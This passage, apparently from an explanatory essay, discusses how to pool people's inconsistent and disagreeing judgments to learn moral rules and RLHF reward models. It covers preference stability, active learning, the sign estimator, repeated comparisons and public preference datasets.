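Zhang and Conitzer also assume that each person has one rule and always follows it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their attributes in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, these six appeared twice per session, and 52 of the 82 recruits gave enough answers for the analysis.

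The researchers measured stability as the share of repetitions in which a person made their own more frequent choice. Somebody who made all 20 choices by flipping a coin would score about 59% on average. Average stability was at least 99% on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% on the three pairs that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs, and no fixed rule can fit all the answers of any of the other 47.

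People seem to change their answers mostly on close calls. They took longer to give an answer that went against their usual choice, and their answers to the divisive pairs were more stable when their estimated weights put the two patients further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). This pattern resembles the random noise in the Moral Machine and kidney models more than Zhang and Conitzer's consistently applied rules.

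Pooling still works despite such slips. If members of both camps in the earlier example slip on 14% of disputed cases, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.72 of its original size, so the designer needs about twice as many answers. The designer can also still detect the camps, because each member takes the same side on two disputed cases 76% of the time instead of 50%. But Theorem 2's guarantee for the majority of learned rules no longer holds, because it relies on recovering each person's rule from perfectly consistent answers. The designer would need a learning method that tolerates errors, and more answers from each person.

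It would be worse if people's rules changed from day to day. To check, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Linear models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of pairs. For simulated people who followed one rule perfectly, the figure was 89%, so most of the disagreement between sessions comes from 60 answers being too few to determine a rule. The remaining six or seven percentage points could come from slips on close calls or from real changes of rule, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

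Models of different people agreed on 78% of pairs, compared with 83% for a single person. This five-point difference probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with one another, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contain less estimation error.

### Which cases to ask about

The framework measures accuracy on the same distribution of cases that the survey uses. Moral Machine generates its own dilemmas, and a real car would meet different ones.

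In an example from Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025), a survey describes a car in a tunnel that must either kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger. In a real tunnel, the car might be able to scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that this third option can change whether sacrificing the passenger is morally required. The Moral Machine policy could score a third outcome, but its 23 attributes cannot represent a risk of injury. More answers to the original dilemmas would not fill that gap, because a guarantee for survey cases does not cover cases that the survey never includes.

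Designers may also have good reasons not to ask about random cases. In active learning, an algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose a rule approves patients whose risk score is below a threshold, which could take any of 1,024 values. Asking about the middle of the remaining range each time finds a consistent person's threshold in ten questions, whereas random cases could take thousands.

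Zhang and Conitzer extend their second method to such designs in Theorem 7, which they state only informally. The designer learns each person's rule with an active learning algorithm and then takes the vote as before. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, this recovers the correct rule with high probability, given enough people and answers, but the theorem includes no bound on how many are needed.

Unstable answers are a concern for the ten-question search because each question brings it closer to the person's threshold, where people waver most, and one wrong answer permanently sends it into the wrong half of the range. Better algorithms can recover from such errors. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared active learning with random questions on simulated people. When answers were noisier on close calls,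 a Bayesian method, which tracks how probable different preferences are, still learned faster than random questioning.

Active learning did less well when people's preferences varied. If the weights changed randomly from one answer to the next, it was more efficient than random questions only when the changes were small. If a person's preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many attributes, it did no better and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions to suit the old preferences.

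Actively choosing cases also lost its advantage when the designer had badly misjudged the form of people's rules, for example by fitting weights to people who followed a short decision tree. Zhang and Conitzer warn that actively chosen cases depend on the set of candidate rules, so a designer cannot simply reuse the answers with a different set. Random cases require more answers at first, but those answers remain usable when the designer or another researcher wants to try a different kind of rule.

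## What does it imply for training language models on feedback from people who disagree?

Developers of language models also collect many people's judgments on particular cases and fit one rule to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one. The developer pools these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney study, written here as

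Pr[annotator prefers answer y to answer z] = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A score difference of 1 in y's favour means a 73% chance of preferring y, and a difference of 3 means a 95% chance. The developer finds the scores that make the collected choices most probable, then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user", because it may not match any actual person.

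Zhang and Conitzer do not discuss language models, so applying their framework here is an interpretation. Under this interpretation, a case is a prompt with two answers, the label is the preferred answer, an agent is an annotator, and C contains every pattern of choices that some reward model could produce.

The framework doesn't match reward modelling exactly, because a reward model does not minimise the number of annotators' choices it contradicts. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and every pair comes up equally often. The ranking A, B, C contradicts the fewest choices. But Bradley–Terry scores order the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, which is 60% for A and 70% for B, because everybody prefers B to C. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. B is a defensible choice, but the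 guarantee for the pooled error minimiser doesn't cover it.

Developers also disagree about how to collect the data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices they face, including how many annotators to hire and whether to average out disagreement, and notes that developers often justify these choices only partly or not at all. The number of annotators and answers they need depends on what they want to learn.

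### What most people prefer

The easiest target is the policy that agrees with as many of the population's judgments as possible. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies this target without assuming that any policy is correct. Each data point is one random person's opinion on one random issue, and the designer must choose from a limited set of candidate policies. For yes-or-no issues, the number of answers that suffices is of order

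VC(C)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

VC(C) is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible combination. It replaces the logarithm of the number of rules, so the bound also covers infinite sets of policies. For a reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer, the VC dimension is at most the number of features.

With this many answers, the share of the sample that each policy matches is probably within ε of the share it would match in the whole population. The policy that matches the most answers in the sample then has a population share within 2ε of the best possible. Qiu calls this method majority vote, but it is the same as the pooled error minimiser.

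For a list of 1,024 policies, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 2,100 people giving one answer each are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. This holds however divided people are, because the designer accepts any policy within ten percentage points of the best. In the earlier example of two camps with 51% and 49% of the population, the two camps' policies match almost the same number of judgments, so either is acceptable. The designer needed 34,000 people in that example only to find out which camp was larger.

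A developer may not want either camp to decide everything. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models and give each a weight. If 30% of people prefer one answer to another, they aim for the models that score it higher to have 30% of the weight. The number of comparisons that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. One annotator per comparison is enough in principle, because the extra noise adds the same amount to the expected error of every candidate set of models and weights.

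Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, one of them with simulated annotators, which averaged between 3.5 and 10 labels per comparison. Two to four reward models were enough to match the split of opinion better than any single model that always picks one side could. The models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many populations would produce the same splits.

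### How much people care

Both targets leave out how strongly people feel. A developer who wants to do the most good overall may prefer to maximise average utility, the mean of how much each person values an answer.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which the two aims conflict. Suppose 70% of people value option 1 one unit above option 2, and the other 30% value it three units below. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so option 2 is better on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people in the first group choose option 1 with probability 0.73, and those in the second with probability 0.05. Option 1 is therefore chosen in 52.6% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. If the minority instead valued option 1 thirty units below option 2, the average difference would be −8.3, but option 1 would still be chosen 51%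 of the time.

Collecting answers from more people would not solve the problem. Suppose everyone in a second population values option 1 more than option 2, by 0.104 units. Each person then chooses option 1 with probability 0.526, the same as its overall share in the first population. If each person answers only once, both populations produce independent choices with a 52.6% chance of option 1. No algorithm can tell the populations apart from these choices, even though option 2 is better on average in the first and option 1 is better in the second.

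This does not contradict Zhang and Conitzer's corollary that one answer per person can be enough. They look for the rule closest to people's personal rules, and they measure distance by counting the cases on which rules differ, regardless of how much anyone cares about them. Under their assumptions, everyone in the 70% would always choose option 1 and everyone in the 30% would always choose option 2, so asking enough people once each would reveal the majority. But no number of answers to this question would reveal how strongly anyone felt, because mild and intense preferences would produce identical answers.

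Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility this lack of information can cost. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(z))), where b sets how sharply choices follow utility. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee that the best option's average utility is less than

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

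times that of its own choice. For b = 5, the factor is about 2.5. To see where it comes from, suppose that a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other. But every comparison comes out almost exactly even, because the minority's strong preference can raise its chance of choosing the special answer only from 50% to 99%. With a tiny adjustment the split is exactly even, and the data then contain no trace of which answer is special.

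RLHF's worst-case factor is higher, somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4 for b = 5, even if training can change the language model without limit. When the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, the factor can grow exponentially with b. Gölz and colleagues prove that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the best possible worst-case factor in both settings. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in direct comparisons. These are all worst-case results, and the factors may be much lower for an ordinary population.

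### When disagreement is symmetric

The 70/30 population is lopsided, with many mild supporters and a few strong opponents. Aouad and colleagues show that one comparison per person is enough to rank options by average utility if disagreement is symmetric. They assume that deviations from average utility have the same distribution as their mirror image, so anyone who likes an answer much more than average has a counterpart who likes it less than average by the same amount.

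A random person is then equally likely to choose either of two answers with the same average utility, and more likely to choose the one with the higher average if they differ. The developer can therefore look for the reward model that contradicts the fewest pooled choices, which applies the principle of Theorem 1 to a different target. Aouad and colleagues call this method the sign estimator, because it uses only the sign of each score difference.

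Standard reward models can still go wrong under symmetry, because they have to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. For normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues show that RLHF weights each person's preferences by the variance of their choices. For one pair of answers, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. Someone who chooses the first answer 95% of the time gets about a fifth of the weight of someone who chooses each answer half the time.

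With linear utilities, the sign estimator's error is the angle between the estimated weights and the population's average weights. This error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For earlier methods of comparable generality, the error shrinks more like n^(−1/k) for k features, so halving it with ten features would take about a thousand times as much data. Minimising contradictions exactly is computationally hard here too, so in practice Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

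They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41° and cut disagreement with the average utilities from about 12% of pairs to 8%. The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But it would fail in the 70/30 example by picking option 1, as RLHF does.

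Aouad and colleagues also tried using information about who gave which answer, as Zhang and Conitzer recommend. They sorted the simulated people into groups and fitted a reward model for each. Two groups did better than standard RLHF but worse than the sign estimator, and three or five groups did worse than two. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting people into more groups left too little data for each, or that the fitting algorithm settled on a poor solution.

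### Asking the same question again

A developer who cannot assume symmetry can ask people to repeat comparisons. As with the two camps, this makes it possible to distinguish populations that look the same when each person answers only once. In the 70/30 population, about 70% of people would make the same choice twice, compared with 50% in the population where everyone has the same slight preference.

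Two answers per person on each task are not always enough. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that ranking options by average utility requires on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats per person and task, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. With enough people, that many repeats is also sufficient.

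To see why repeats are necessary, let p be one person's probability of choosing the first option. The chance of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree d, so two populations with the same averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d produce identical data. But the person's utility difference is log(p/(1 − p)) divided by b, which is not a polynomial, so its average can be positive in one of these populations and negative in the other. The two populations in the 70/30 example show this for d = 1.

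The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their repeats and average the estimates. It needs far more repeats, of order 1/Δ². Utility differences cannot exceed 1, so the method caps estimates at 1. For a person whose true difference is 1, estimates can then be too low but never too high. This creates a bias of order 1/√d, and adding more people does not reduce it. Distinguishing options 0.01 apart therefore requires d of order 10,000.

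Aiyer and Shao avoid this bias by writing the utility difference as an infinite series:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The developer can estimate p² without bias by checking whether a person chose the first option twice in a row, p³ by checking for three in a row, and so on. With d repeats, the only bias comes from omitting the terms after the first d, and this bias shrinks exponentially with d.

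How fast the gap shrinks depends heavily on b. Aiyer and Shao's bound on the bias requires 18 repeats for a gap of 0.01 if b = 1, and about 640 if b = 5. With the largest possible utility difference, people make the same choice 73% of the time if b = 1 and 99% of the time if b = 5. The larger b needs more repeats because people who almost never waver provide little information about how strong their preferences are.

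The average number of comparisons per person can be much lower than these maximums. One of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms draws a random number of repeats for each person and gives more weight to the later terms from those who answer many times. In their simulations, the average was between 1 and 2.24. The number of people still grows with 1/Δ², so the method needs a large crowd as well as repeats.

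This relies on two assumptions about people. The first is that a person's repeated answers are independent given their preferences. That is doubtful if the same pair appears twenty times in a row and the person remembers their last choice. Spreading the repeats over several days, as Boerstler and colleagues did with kidney patients, would help but make the survey slower and more expensive.

The second is that b is known and the same for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes models in which each annotator has their own b. Under such models, we can learn only the product of b and the utility difference from a person's choices. Someone who chooses consistently might care a great deal or might just be a careful annotator, and repeating the comparisons cannot show which. A developer who treats b as equal for everyone will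 give careful annotators more influence over the estimated average.

### The data that developers have

The public datasets differ widely in how they divide answers among people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, and compares it with two earlier ones, PRISM and Anthropic's HH. Arena is a website where users submit prompts and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Aiyer and Shao report the Arena figures used here, which are for January 2024.

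| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 (mean) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) |
| Arena | 90,000 | 240,000 | 2.7 (mean) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) |

HH has many answers from few people. Even if its annotators were a random sample, a view held by half the population could easily be held by anywhere from 41% to 59% of 115 people, however many questions each of them answered. Arena has many users who each cast only two or three votes, which suits estimates of what most people prefer. But it is a poor source for estimating average utility, because a user's votes need not concern the same task. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena's top-ranked model could be less useful on average than one ranked below it.

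Community Alignment lies in between. Sixty-seven answers per person are enough to look for lasting differences between people, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But Aiyer and Shao's methods need repeated answers from one person to the same prompt, and neither feature provides those.

Collecting more judgments also helps less if the options are too similar. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models for sets of four answers to everyday prompts. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security, so annotators who wanted such an answer could not choose it. In the two-camp example, if pairs that divide the camps come up half as often, the designer needs about twice as many people to find the larger camp. If those pairs never come up, the designer cannot find it with any number of people.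 Zhang and colleagues also found that asking one model for four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% on average.

When human answers are scarce, a developer can have a language model predict most of the answers and ask people only where its predictions are likely to be poor. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose these questions by their expected benefit to the person concerned. Their method can give extra weight to people whom the predictions represent badly and to any group the developer wants to prioritise. With true labels for 20% of comparisons and predictions for the rest, the trained models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from true labels for every comparison. Choosing the questions on which the predicting model was least certain, with the same weights, achieved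 40% to 49%.

These training experiments used profiles with synthetic preferences, so the gains may be smaller with real annotators, who tire and change their minds. The weights also strongly affect which profiles get true labels. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, without giving extra weight to badly represented ones, that tenth received over a third of the true labels. The training data, which mix true and predicted labels, became less accurate on average for the other profiles. The trained models changed much less. In the two collections of profiles where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the weights, each measure of how well the models predicted the preferences of profiles in the training data varied by at most 0.13 percentage points.
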